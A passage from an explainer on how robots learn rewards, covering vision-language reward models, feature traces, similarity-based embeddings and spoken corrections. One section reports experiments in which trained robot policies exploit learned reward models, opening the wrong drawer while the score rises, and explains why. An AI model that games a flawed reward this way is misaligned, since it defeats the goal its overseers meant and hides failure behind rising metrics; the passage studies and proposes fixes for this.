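Labelling was about 1.85 times faster per label than with overall preferences, because people watched each pair of videos once and then answered several questions about it. But people gave about five labels per pair in the toast task, and at that rate a pair would take roughly 2.7 times as long as a single overall judgement. People chose their own aspects only in that task, so they had less freedom than the method's name suggests. The researchers fixed the aspects in advance for the other three tasks, which is a lighter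 version of the designer's old job of listing features.

### One reward model for every task

All of these networks are trained from scratch for each new task. Since 2025, several groups have instead trained general-purpose reward models, which score a video of any robot task against a written instruction. These reward models are built on vision-language models, which have learned from huge numbers of images and texts, so they can recognise a drawer or a mug without anyone coding a feature for it.

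Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained such a model to score each attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (every requirement met). Most robot recordings show successes, so they made failures out of them. For example, they kept a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot but changed the instruction to "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut videos short to show half-finished tasks. Without these artificial failures, the smaller of their two models had an average error of 1.45 points, up from 0.85.

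On 2,831 test episodes, the larger model was off by 0.67 points on average. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85. Those general models date from 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how the best current ones would do. Lee and colleagues then used the scores for reinforcement learning on a real arm, in which the robot tries the task repeatedly and shifts towards whatever scored well. They tested success over 20 trials:

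| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person watching | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by training on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. Its model learns progress from successful demonstrations by assuming that a run is half finished at its halfway point. That assumption doesn't work for failed runs, so the model also learns from pairs that nobody has to judge by hand, such as a success and a failure at the same task, with the success labelled as better. On new recordings from scenes that were not in the training data, the model's agreement with the true ranking of failed, partly successful and successful runs (1 would be perfect) was 0.31 with progress alone,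 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 with failed runs added as well. In 45 minutes or less of training on a real arm, Robometer raised success on one task from 20% to 85%, while the smaller RoboReward model reached 55%.

Tasks like these no longer need hand-written features, though long tasks still take extra work. *Grana* (2026) describes a model that scores unseen short tasks without further training, but its developers adapted it to each of five tasks lasting several minutes.

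A larger gap is that RoboReward's scale rates the final state, not how the robot reached it. A cup that arrives safely at the shelf can earn a 5 whether the robot carried it around the laptop or over it. Torne and colleagues likewise say that Robometer and RoboReward measure progress and ignore other things people care about. The coffee robot's owner would still need a way to tell it about the laptop.

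### When the score follows the wrong cue

A learned reward may respond to something that usually accompanies success instead of success itself. The example of the table's right edge was invented, but experiments have found many real cases.

Some scoring errors come from the wording of the instruction. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, reworded instructions for 2,390 robot runs without changing their meaning, then checked whether any run got both a failing and a passing score. When the rewording switched between describing an action and describing its result, GPT-5.1 gave contradictory scores on 30% of runs and the larger RoboReward model on 11%. Larger general models were not reliably more consistent, so training on scored robot runs seems to help more than size does.

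Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The strongest models' final scores were good enough to pick out the better runs. But their moment-by-moment scores followed how much of the run had passed more closely than what the robot had achieved, and no model indicated when what mattered wasn't visible to the camera.

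The best-documented error is rewarding a robot for handling the wrong object. In a case from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot told to put an onion in a pot put an egg on it instead, and the larger RoboReward model gave it 5 out of 5. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, found the same error in several models, even in simple scenes. The training data for both RoboReward and Robometer included videos paired with the wrong instruction, which should discourage this error.

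Such errors matter more in training than in testing, because a robot that is learning to raise its score will find them. In one simulated task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward rose throughout training and the robot never once completed the task. That failure is at least easy to notice. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found one that is not. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle of several drawers and counted how often it opened the middle drawer and how often it failed by opening the upper one. The rates began at 17.2% and 14.1%, and changed by these numbers of percentage points:

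| Reward used in training | Middle drawer | Upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, larger model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own record of the drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Success rose in every case, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem. The pattern held on a real arm, where training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

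Robometer also looked accurate beforehand, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most of the failures were runs that achieved almost nothing, which are easy to score low. It scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time, little better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the rise with a formula. Training usually penalises a policy for straying far from where it started, and under that penalty the best new policy multiplies the old frequency of each outcome by exp(k × reward), then rescales so that the frequencies add up to 100%. Here is an invented example with k = 2:

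| Outcome | Before | Reward | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 20% | 0.8 | 37% |
| Wrong drawer | 15% | 0.7 | 23% |
| No drawer | 65% | 0.25 | 40% |

Training makes the robot open the wrong drawer more often, even though doing so scores lower than opening the right one, because both outcomes replace the many runs that open nothing. An engineer can therefore check for the problem before training by seeing whether any kind of failure scores higher than the runs it would replace. On a second task, stacking cubes, Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase them in the other two.

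They also found a fix that needs no human labels. Before Robometer scores a run, they redraw the video so that every object the instruction doesn't name stays in its starting position. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward, and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points while success rose by 14.1. But redrawing the video also hides damage. If the robot knocked over a cup of coffee while opening the middle drawer, the video Robometer scores would still show the cup standing.

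## Can a person teach a robot one feature at a time?

A network that learns a reward from whole demonstrations has to learn both which aspects of the task matter and how much weight each deserves. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) separated these steps in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*. When the robot's current features can't explain a correction, the robot stops and asks the person to teach the missing feature, such as closeness to a laptop. It then learns how much weight to give that feature. In 2022, Bobu and colleagues extended the method so that a person could build a whole reward this way, starting with no features.

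### Moving from strong to weak

The owner can teach the robot closeness by giving feature traces, which are short motions from states where a feature is strong to states where it is weak. The owner holds the cup over the middle of the laptop, where closeness is strongest, and moves it outwards until it is far enough away. The owner then repeats this in other directions and from other heights, because copies of the same trace would add nothing. Asking the owner for numbers, such as 0.7 for one position of the cup and 0.2 for another, would be the most direct method, but people find traces easier to give. A network would also need a great many of these numerical labels, and people are unreliable at choosing exact values.

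Suppose the robot records four states along a trace, with the cup 0, 10, 20 and 30 centimetres from the laptop's centre. The owner hasn't given any of them a number, but each state should have more closeness than every later one, which makes six ordered pairs. A neural network φ gives each state a score, and the probability that state s has more of the feature than state s′ is

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

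This is the noisily rational formula again, except that it models which state has more closeness and not which one the owner prefers. Because it allows for error, a slight wobble back towards the laptop won't ruin a trace. Training minimises the ordering loss, which adds up over every pair in which s came before s′ in the same trace:

L_ord = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′)

If an untrained network scores the first state at 0.5 and the second at 0.6, the probability of the correct order is 0.475 and the pair adds 0.74 to the loss. If training changes the scores to 0.9 and 0.6, the probability rises to 0.574 and the loss falls to 0.55.

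Ordering alone isn't enough, because it never compares one trace with another. Suppose the scores fall from 1.0 to 0.6 on a trace to the left of the laptop, and from 0.5 to 0 on a trace to the right. Both traces are in the correct order, but the network rates a cup 30 centimetres to the left as closer to the laptop than a cup directly above it. Bobu and colleagues therefore assume that all traces start at the feature's highest value and end at its lowest. For every pair of starts and every pair of ends, they add a second loss that is smallest when the network can't tell which state has more of the feature:

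L_equiv = −Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)]

The two starts, scored 1.0 and 0.5, contribute 1.45 to this loss, while equal scores would contribute the minimum of 1.39. The network trains on L_ord + λL_equiv, where λ sets the weight of L_equiv.

A few traces produce many training comparisons. In the experiments, traces averaged 31 states, so one trace gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, and ten give 4,650. Most of these are redundant, because the 30 comparisons between neighbouring states in a trace imply the rest. The ten starts form 45 equivalence pairs, and the ten ends form another 45. With so few equivalence pairs, training can settle on a network that orders each trace correctly but gives the starts different scores. To prevent this, Bobu and colleagues include each equivalence pair five times and set λ to 10. This gives the equivalence pairs a total weight of 90 × 5 × 10 = 4,500,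 about the same as the ordered pairs.

They also rescale the network's output to run from 0 to 1, so that reward weights on different features are comparable. If a trace can't start at the feature's highest value, the person can label its start or end with a percentage. For a start labelled 80%, training adds 20% of the feature's range to the score before comparing it with the other starts.

### Going back to the original push

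The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, so at first the feature has no effect on the reward. A trace shows the robot how to measure closeness, but not whether the owner wants more or less of it. For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes traces as a purely supplementary form of feedback, which needs another kind of input to set the reward. Here the robot already has that input, because it stored the push that it couldn't explain.

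The robot in the third section had only a height feature, so it could only wrongly interpret a push away from the laptop as a correction towards more height. Once the owner has taught it closeness, it can calculate that the push changed closeness more than height, and it updates only the closeness weight, using the one-feature rule from the second section. The arm then returns to where it was before the lesson, and the robot plans a new path and continues its task.

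This works only if the owner knows why they pushed the robot. Bobu and colleagues consider that a fair assumption, since the owner has just made the correction.

If the robot starts with no features, the person teaches each feature with traces and then gives a few demonstrations of the whole task. The robot sets the feature weights by matching the feature totals of the demonstrations, as in the first section.

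### What ten traces can teach

Bobu and colleagues first tested the method on a real arm with seven joints. Someone who knew how the algorithm worked taught it six features:

| Feature | How the teacher moved the arm |
|---|---|
| Distance from the table | From high up down to the table |
| Tilt of the cup | From upside down to upright |
| Closeness to the laptop | From above its centre out to 30 centimetres |
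| Closeness to a laptop in a new place | The same, with the laptop in various positions |
| Closeness to a person | Away from the person, further in front than to the sides |
| Being over or between two objects | Away from each object, and away from the line between them |

The researchers checked each learned feature against the true one at 10,000 positions across the arm's whole reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to learn table distance and laptop closeness well. The last feature was the hardest, and with ten traces the network learned roughly where the objects were but blurred the finer shape around them. Its input was 27 numbers giving the positions of every joint and object. When the researchers cut the input to the nine numbers that mattered, the network recovered the finer shape, so irrelevant inputs caused part of the difficulty.

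They then compared the method with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which learns the reward from demonstrations alone. In each of three tasks, the robot lacked one feature, for the laptop, the table or the person. It had one other feature that mattered and one, the cup's tilt, that didn't. The deep network received the same known features and up to ten demonstrations, chosen to be as informative as possible. Demonstrations averaged 61 states, about twice the length of traces.

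With equal numbers of traces and demonstrations, the taught features gave a reward closer to the true one than the demonstrations did (p < 0.0001), and the robot planned better paths with it (p = 0.0001). The error fell steadily with more traces but not with more demonstrations. One likely reason is that a trace starts above the laptop, in the states the robot should score worst, while a good demonstration avoids that space and so contains no examples of them.

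These tests suited the method because the robot was missing exactly one feature in each task, and the teacher knew what that feature was and how the algorithm would use the traces.

### Novice teachers

Bobu and colleagues next asked 12 people, all with technical backgrounds but new to the method, to teach the table, laptop and person features. Because of the pandemic, participants used a mouse to drag a simulated arm instead of moving the real one. Each person first practised on another feature and saw what the robot had learned, then gave ten traces for each of the three features.

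The participants' features were much better than untrained networks (p < 0.0001) and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.0964), although a study this small could have missed a real difference. Several participants said they knew which motion they wanted to show but found it hard to make with a mouse. Before seeing any results, participants whose features were better than average were more confident that the robot had learned correctly (p = 0.001).

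A feature is only useful if it leads to a better reward, so the researchers used the features from both groups to learn rewards. An expert supplied the corrections or demonstrations that set the weights. The results compare with deep inverse reinforcement learning as follows:

| What the robot had to learn | With an expert's features | With novices' features |
|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Better | Better |
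| The whole reward, from scratch | Better, though the paths were no better when only one feature mattered | No reliable advantage |

When only one feature is missing, the robot combines the learned feature with others that are exact, but when it learns all the features from scratch, the reward combines the errors in every one. Bobu and colleagues point out that the deep network had an advantage in this comparison, because its demonstrations came from an expert moving the real arm, while the novices worked in a simulator. They expect novices to get better results with a real arm, but the study doesn't show this.

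The participants also knew which feature to teach, because the researchers described it and showed them a picture of its values. An owner at home would have to work out which feature the robot was missing, as well as how to teach it.

### What is hard to trace

To trace a feature, a person has to move the robot's arm so that the feature gradually declines. This is easy for distances but harder for slowing down near objects, and Bobu and colleagues doubt that people would know how to trace something as abstract as comfort. Hard limits are also difficult to trace, because a feature that switches from forbidden to allowed at a boundary has no gradual decline to follow.

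The robot also needs the right inputs. It had 27 numbers for positions and nine for the rotation of its hand. Networks that trained on all 36 often picked up accidental patterns, which made the person feature and the feature for a laptop in a new place much worse. The main experiments therefore used only positions or only rotations. The researchers also tried choosing the inputs automatically by training briefly on each set with half of the traces and testing on the other half. This picked the right set about 85% of the time, but a wrong choice made the feature worse. A robot could instead ask its owner whether the feature is about position or rotation. The method could not handle camera images, which contain far more numbers.

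Traces can also be dangerous to give, since they begin where the robot should never be. An owner can safely teach closeness to a laptop with an empty cup, but teaching closeness to a person means holding the arm right in front of them. In *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*, Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2024) avoided this by letting the teacher move a virtual arm seen through a headset. They taught the table, laptop and person features with both the virtual arm and a real one, using ten traces at a time, and the errors were similar. For the laptop, the virtual traces gave a lower average error, perhaps because the headset showed a translucent column above the laptop that marked where to start. The researchers gave all the traces themselves, so they have not shown that novices would do as well.

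Ordinary traces are also not enough when a feature depends on a condition, such as avoiding the laptop only when the cup is open. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* added "no preference" traces, along which the feature should stay constant. The researchers traced away from the laptop with an open cup, then gave the same number of no-preference traces with a closed one. The original type of network learned the same feature for both cups because its inputs didn't include whether the cup was open. Two networks that received descriptions of the objects learned with almost no error that the laptop didn't matter when the cup was closed. But the researchers chose the list of object properties by hand, so a designer would still have had to think of including whether a cup is open.

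### Features that matter only sometimes

In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) handle changing contexts by reshaping features the robot already has. In their view, an owner who worries about the laptop when the cup is full but not when it is empty has the same preference for protecting the laptop in both cases, but the distance between the cup and the laptop matters more when the cup is full. They therefore keep the reward weight unchanged and learn a calibrated feature, a version of the original that also depends on the rest of the scene.

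For example, suppose closeness to the laptop is 0.7 at some position and has a weight of −2. The calibrated value might stay at 0.7 when the cup is full, giving a reward of −1.4, and fall to 0 when the cup is empty, giving a reward of 0. This gives a linear reward the kind of combined feature it needs, as described in the third section.

To teach this, a person compares two states and picks the one in which the robot better respects a particular feature. For example, they might prefer an empty mug near the laptop to a full one at the same distance. The person can also call the two states equal. If the stove is off, any two distances from it are equally good, and the network learns from such answers when a feature doesn't matter. The training loss resembles the one for traces, with the "equal" answers weighted ten times as heavily.

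Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method with simulated people and a simulated arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. Each method learned its features from 100 answers, then learned each new reward from a small number of ordinary comparisons. With 5 to 10 comparisons, calibrated features made the reward up to 15% more accurate than the best alternative, and they needed about a tenth as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy. The setup gave the method some help by identifying which of the three features depended on context, so all 100 answers went to that one. When all three depended on context and the method had to divide 300 answers among them, its lead was smaller.

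Twelve people then taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. They gave 100 answers for each. After as few as 25 answers, they rated the calibrated features a significantly better match for their preferences than the original ones. Ratings improved again after 50 answers and then levelled off.

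Their preferences also differed. For the utensil, six people shared one general pattern and the other six described five variations, so a designer who wrote one rule for sharp objects would have suited about half of them.

This method needs features that people can understand, because each question asks about one by name. It can adjust a feature such as closeness to the laptop, but it can't discover that the laptop matters. Randomly chosen questions also left gaps. In simulation, some calibrated features still changed with distance from the stove when it was off.

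### Teaching without naming the feature

Bobu and Peng contrast teaching features one by one with tasks that reveal at once everything a person cares about. In one such task, from *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show a person three trajectories and ask which two are most alike. Suppose the robot carries the coffee low around the left of the laptop in the first, low around the right in the second, and straight over the keyboard in the third. An owner who cares about the laptop will pair the first two, even though the motions look quite different, and won't have to mention the laptop to do so.

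A network turns each trajectory into an embedding, a short list of numbers, and d is the squared distance between two embeddings. If the person pairs A with B and leaves out C, the loss is

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0)

plus the same expression with A and B swapped. The margin α sets how much further away C should be. If α is 1, d(A, B) is 4 and d(A, C) is 2, the first part of the loss is 3. It reaches zero once C is at least 1 further from A than B is. Training therefore pulls similar trajectories together and pushes different ones apart.

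The robot can reuse the embedding for many preferences. An owner might want a favourite mug close to the table one day, in case it falls, and higher up the next day, when steam from a meal is interfering with the robot's sensors. Height matters on both days, so the robot only has to learn a new reward on top of the same embedding.

SIRL, which learns features from people's answers about which trajectories are similar, needs many more answers than trace-based methods need traces. On a simulated arm whose trajectories contained 2,037 numbers each, a network trained with SIRL on 100 answers predicted preferences no better than an untrained network. With 1,000 answers, SIRL beat every alternative, including networks trained on the same number of ordinary preference comparisons. Those networks often did worse than an untrained one, apparently because they had learned accidental patterns from their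 training preferences.

Ten people then gave 100 similarity answers each, and the researchers pooled them. The embedding predicted the true features about twice as well as an untrained network (p < 0.0001). It also improved predictions of what people preferred, even for a person whose similarity answers were not in the training data (p = 0.043). The gains were much smaller than in simulation. Some participants struggled to choose the more similar pair when one pair of trajectories matched in height and another in distance from the laptop. They had to decide which feature mattered more, so their answers may have reflected their preferences as well as what they noticed.

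Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) avoid asking extra questions. Their method, *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (CLEA), learns from the options people try while customising a robot. They asked 25 people to design signals for a small wheeled robot that finds lost items, using thousands of videos, sounds and head movements. People saw up to 100 options at a time and tried the ones that looked interesting. CLEA uses the same kind of loss as SIRL, but each group of three contains either two options the person tried and one they ignored, or one they tried and two they ignored. Trying an option took about 9 seconds, compared with 27 for choosing a favourite from three.

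The researchers tested the resulting embeddings on rankings by 42 new people. For videos and sounds, combining CLEA with a network that learns to reconstruct its input gave the most accurate predictions. For head movements, CLEA did no better than an untrained network when a neural network predicted the rankings. When the reward was a weighted sum instead, an embedding trained with CLEA did best in 13 of 15 comparisons across the three kinds of signal. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) also learns preferences from rankings with features derived from data, and evaluates both what the robot learns and how people perceive teaching it.

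The four methods ask people for different kinds of knowledge:

| Method | What the person has to know | Input in the study with people |
|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | How to move the robot from more of the feature to less | 10 traces per feature |
| Calibrated features | What the named feature means and when it matters | Up to 100 answers per feature |
| SIRL | Which trajectories seem alike | 1,000 answers from 10 people |
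| CLEA | Which options seem worth trying | About 1,800 trials from 25 people |

People don't strictly need to name a feature to demonstrate it with a trace. An owner who can't describe what makes an arm's posture awkward might still be able to move it from an awkward pose to a relaxed one. But when people can't say what should change, as with a natural walk, only SIRL and CLEA offer a way to teach the feature. The SIRL researchers didn't test this, because they told participants that the relevant features were height and distance from the laptop.

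CLEA comes closer, since nobody told its users what to look for. Dennler and colleagues note that head movements for fear and excitement can have very similar joint angles but very different meanings. A network trained only to reconstruct the movements will place them close together, whereas CLEA can separate them if people tend to try one and ignore the other. People could skim the head movements as simple graphs, but Dennler and colleagues expect more complex robot motions to need better summaries. The method also depends on users being curious enough to try alternatives. An owner who already likes the way the robot carries coffee has little reason to try other ways, so the robot would get little new data.

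## How does a spoken or typed correction change what a robot does?

An owner who sees the coffee heading for the laptop may find it easier to say "stay away from the laptop" than to hold the arm aside or give ten feature traces. A program then has to turn the sentence into something the robot's controller can use. Depending on the system, the sentence can change the cost that a planner minimises, the way a joystick moves the arm, the reward, or the instruction given to a policy. This choice affects which sentences work and how long their effects last. None of these systems adds a feature to the robot's list, and some robots have no such list.

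### Phrases matched to hand-written constraints

*Real-time natural language corrections for assistive robotic manipulators* (Broad, Arkin and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that lets people correct a robot arm in words while it is moving. The system matches each phrase to one of a set of constraints that engineers wrote in advance, and a motion planner then looks for a path that satisfies the constraint. This approach needs little training data.

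Language therefore had the same limits as hand-written features. The owner could say "stay away from the laptop" if the engineers had written a constraint for distance from an object, but no wording would get the robot to keep the cup level if the engineers had written nothing about tilt. The planner also needed a full model of how the robot's surroundings behave.

### A sentence as a cost map

In 2022, Sharma and colleagues replaced the list of constraints with a neural network. The network receives the sentence, a picture of the table from above and the position of the robot's hand. It produces a cost map, which gives every point in the picture a cost, and a similar map for speed. It also produces a mask, which marks each point as 1 (the cost applies) or 0 (it doesn't). The robot multiplies the map by the mask and adds the result to its planner's existing cost:

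new cost = task cost + safety cost + map × mask

Suppose the planner gives the route over the laptop a cost of 10 and the route around it a cost of 12. If the correction "stay away from the laptop" adds 6 to the first route and 1 to the second, the totals become 16 and 13, so the robot goes around.

The mask also shows which kind of correction the owner gave. For "stay away from the laptop" or "go slower", the mask is 1 everywhere, and the robot keeps the extra cost while it finishes the task. For "go to the left of the laptop", the mask is 1 only along a path to that spot. The robot suspends its original goal, goes to the spot and then resumes the original goal.

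Sharma and colleagues trained the network on 100 simulated scenes, each containing two of four grocery items. They used paths from a planner to teach it where to go. For "stay away", they used a formula that makes the cost highest at the object's centre and lower further out. The formula amounts to a hand-written feature for closeness, which the network learned to apply to whichever object the sentence named.

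Their planner got stuck in 6.4% of the simulated problems. One sentence solved 81% of these failures, and a second raised that to 93%. Overall success rose from 94% to 98% with one sentence and 99% with two. But the planner already had the coordinates of its goal, so the sentence only had to get it past an obstacle. In a harder test, the sentence was the robot's only source of information about what to do. Success was 69% on problems that the planner could solve when it had the coordinates, and it depended heavily on the type of instruction:

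| Instruction | Success |
|---|---|
| Move in a direction, or change speed | 100% |
| Stay away from an object | 95% |
| Go above an object | 77% |
| Go in front of it | 76% |
| Go below it | 66% |
| Go to its right | 49% |
| Go to its left | 45% |
| Go behind it | 20% |

The coffee owner's request is one of the easy ones. Instructions to go left of an object worked 82% of the time on short paths and 12% on long ones, so drawing a long path without gaps was much of the difficulty. Instructions to go behind an object worked only 17% of the time even on short paths.

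On a real robot arm, the system followed 17 of 20 instructions phrased in new ways, but only 4 of 10 that referred to new objects. It could handle cups, a plate, a fork and a ketchup bottle, but not a book, a banana or a screwdriver. Vision models have improved greatly since 2022, so a system built today would probably recognise more objects.

Even with better recognition, the network couldn't represent "keep the cup upright", because it only produces maps of position and speed. Sharma and colleagues point out that a designer could add maps for other quantities, such as force. The designer no longer has to write a constraint for every phrase but still has to decide which quantities a sentence can change.

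### Changing what the joystick does

A joystick has two axes, but moving a robot's hand freely takes six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, use language to choose which motions the two axes control. With their system, LILAC, a person steers throughout. A network takes in the scene and the latest sentence, and produces a matrix B with one column for each axis. If z is the position of the joystick, the arm's motion is

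a = Bz

For example, while the owner is steering the cup to a shelf, pushing the joystick to the right might move the cup by (0.8, 0.6, 0), mostly forwards and partly to the left. If the owner says "away from the laptop", the same push might move it by (0, 1, 0), straight to the left. Each correction lasts until the person gives a new one or presses a button to dismiss it.

The system uses GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to decide whether a correction depends on the objects in the scene, as "towards the blue marker" does. "Tilt down a little bit" doesn't, so the network ignores the objects and can learn that correction from one example instead of several in different scenes. Cui and colleagues taught the robot five desk tasks with 50 demonstrations and less than two hours of recorded corrections.

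Twelve university students tried LILAC on three tasks each, along with a version that took one instruction and no corrections, and a policy that worked by itself. They completed significantly more tasks with LILAC than with either alternative, and rated it significantly higher on six of seven questions. The independent policy had learned from the same small set of demonstrations as LILAC, far fewer than such policies usually need, so the study doesn't show that shared control would beat a well-trained independent policy.

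Some participants gave so many corrections that they were moving the arm one axis at a time, which is slow. LILAC also processes each sentence separately, so it can't handle "undo that" or "no, the other way".

### Learning from "move farther from the stove"

LILAC's network doesn't change while people use it, so the owner has to steer the next cup around the laptop too. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn a reward from people's remarks. A person watches one trajectory and says how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove". The method first appeared in a conference paper, *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024).

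The system first has to learn what such remarks mean. Its training examples consist of two trajectories, A and B, and a sentence describing how B differs from A. One network turns each trajectory into an embedding φ, and another turns the sentence into an embedding ψ of the same length. Training minimises

−log σ(ψ·(φ_B − φ_A))

where σ is the function from the section on comparisons. The loss is small when the sentence's embedding points in the same direction as the change from A to B. These sentences describe differences and not preferences, so "move faster" is a correct label for a faster trajectory even if nobody wants the robot to hurry.

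When the owner then says "move farther from the laptop" about a trajectory with embedding φ, the system treats φ + ψ as the embedding of an imaginary better trajectory and trains the reward to score it above φ. The owner could have made other remarks but chose to talk about the laptop, so moving away from it probably matters more than moving faster or slower. The system therefore also trains the reward to score φ + ψ above the trajectories those other remarks would have produced.

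Here is a simplified example. Suppose the embeddings contain two numbers, for laptop distance and speed, and the reward is a weighted sum of them with both weights at zero. "Farther" is (1, 0), "faster" is (0, 1) and "slower" is (0, −1). With a step size of 1, the system makes these changes to the weights:

| Comparison | Change in weights |
|---|---|
| Farther, against no change | (0.5, 0) |
| Farther, against faster | (0.5, −0.5) |
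| Farther, against slower | (0.5, 0.5) |

The system averages the last two changes to get (0.5, 0), then adds this to the first change. The new weights are (1, 0). The owner's choice of topic therefore changed the weights as much as the direction of the remark did.

The robot can also use the same embeddings to improve a trajectory without learning a reward. It looks for a trajectory that differs from the current one in the way the person asked. But this method doesn't use earlier remarks, and in simulation it could get stuck alternating between good trajectories without reaching the best one. A learned reward avoids this by using every remark so far.

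Yang and colleagues asked ten people to teach a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each person gave 20 remarks in one condition and 20 ordinary comparisons in the other. Remarks led to ratings 23.9% higher on average. Each remark also took 11.3% less time than a comparison, even though people had to type it. People watched one trajectory before making a remark and two before making a comparison.

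Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, says that language makes learning almost twice as fast. If each remark takes only 11.3% less time than a comparison, that would mean people need a little over half as many remarks as comparisons. But people didn't find remarks easier in every way, as eight of the ten considered comparisons convenient and only six said this of language.

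In Hirota and colleagues' later study, choosing which trajectory to show next, instead of picking one at random, raised ratings by another 8.31%.

The robot has no hand-written features, but the researchers used some to create the training sentences. For the spoon task, these were speed, distance from the pan and success at picking up the spoon. Yang and colleagues say their model can't handle remarks about objects missing from its training data, so a robot trained this way wouldn't understand one about a laptop.

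### Adding a sentence to a push

An owner can also push the arm and speak at the same time. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the push and the words to update the weights on a fixed list of features.

In the third section, a person pushed the robot away from a laptop with a lamp beside it. The push changed the weight on closeness to the laptop by −0.4 and the weight on closeness to the lamp by −0.3, so the robot learned to avoid the lamp as well.

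QuickLAP gives the owner's words to a language model, along with the current weights, a description of the scene and the changes that the push made to the features. The model first picks the features that the sentence is about. For each of these, it then estimates how much the weight should change (μ) and how confident it is in that estimate. The robot's update amounts to a weighted average of what the push and the sentence suggest:

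change in weight = (1 − κ) × αΔΦ + κμ

ΔΦ is the change the push made to the feature, α is the learning rate, and κ runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the model's confidence. For features the sentence isn't about, the robot uses a tiny α, so their weights barely change.

In this invented example, the model proposes a change of −0.2 to both weights for the vague sentence, with κ at 0.2. For the specific sentence, it proposes a change of −1 to the laptop weight, with κ at 0.8.

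| What the owner says while pushing | Laptop weight changes by | Lamp weight changes by |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| "Stay away!" | −0.36 | −0.28 |
| "Stay away from the laptop!" | −0.88 | About 0 |

"Stay away!" fits both objects, so the robot relies mostly on the push, and the lamp problem remains. Naming the laptop solves it.

In a simulation with a robot arm, Abi Nader and colleagues found that the error in the learned weights was 0.102 with pushes alone and 0.044 with QuickLAP. Using language only to select the relevant features barely reduced the error (0.100). Most of the gain came from the language model's estimate of how much the weights should change. A version that ignored the push when updating the weights did just as well (0.043), although its language model still received a description of what the push had changed.

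The physical correction mattered more with ordinary users. Fifteen non-experts corrected a simulated car by turning a steering wheel and talking. QuickLAP learned more accurate weights than a method using steering alone (p = 0.040) or the language-only version (p = 0.015). People often said things like "move to the right lane", which don't correspond to any one feature. One person said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards the obstacle, and another said "coin" instead of "cone". QuickLAP handled both mistakes because it could use what the person said to correct for the bad steering, and the scene to correct for the wrong word.

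Participants found QuickLAP easier to understand than a method that learns from steering alone, but not significantly easier to use. In the studies, QuickLAP took about three to six seconds to record and interpret each correction, which is a long time when a cup is already approaching a keyboard. Abi Nader and colleagues expect smaller models to bring the delay below a second. QuickLAP also needs the right features from the start, because naming a laptop doesn't create a feature for it.

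### Correcting large robot policies

Many robots now use a vision-language-action model, a large policy that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. These policies usually have no separate reward or cost function to adjust, so the simplest way to correct one is to change its instruction.

The policy may not follow the new instruction. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) tested corrections about how to do a task, such as "Lower the gripper further down before closing it." In a manual check of 50 failures, 44 of the corrections identified the cause, and the robot was physically able to carry out all 50. But giving the policy these corrections worked less well than letting it try again, and the timing of the corrections didn't explain the shortfall. "Go around the laptop" is also an instruction about how to do a task, so a policy like this might bring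 the right cup to the right shelf and still carry it over the laptop.

A correction that changes the task itself can fail for a different reason. In tests from *RoboThink* (2026), a robot began the wrong task and then received the right instruction after it had carried out three short batches of movements. It completed the corrected task only 7% of the time. When it first retraced its movements, success rose to 91%. Retracing put the robot back in a position from which it had learned to do the new task. (This helps with a misplaced arm, but not with spilled coffee.)

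The wording of an instruction also affects how well a robot performs. In the same work, rephrasing instructions roughly halved a policy's success rate. When a separate AI agent rewrote the instructions for another policy, that policy's success rate rose from 76% to 90% without further training. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026), Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy set the threshold for stepping in using cases where rewording made the robot perform worse.

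### Does the correction last?

If the owner says "stay away from the laptop" today, whether the robot remembers it tomorrow depends on what the sentence changed:

| System | What the sentence changes | What remains after the task |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | The planner's cost | Nothing, unless someone saves the sentence |
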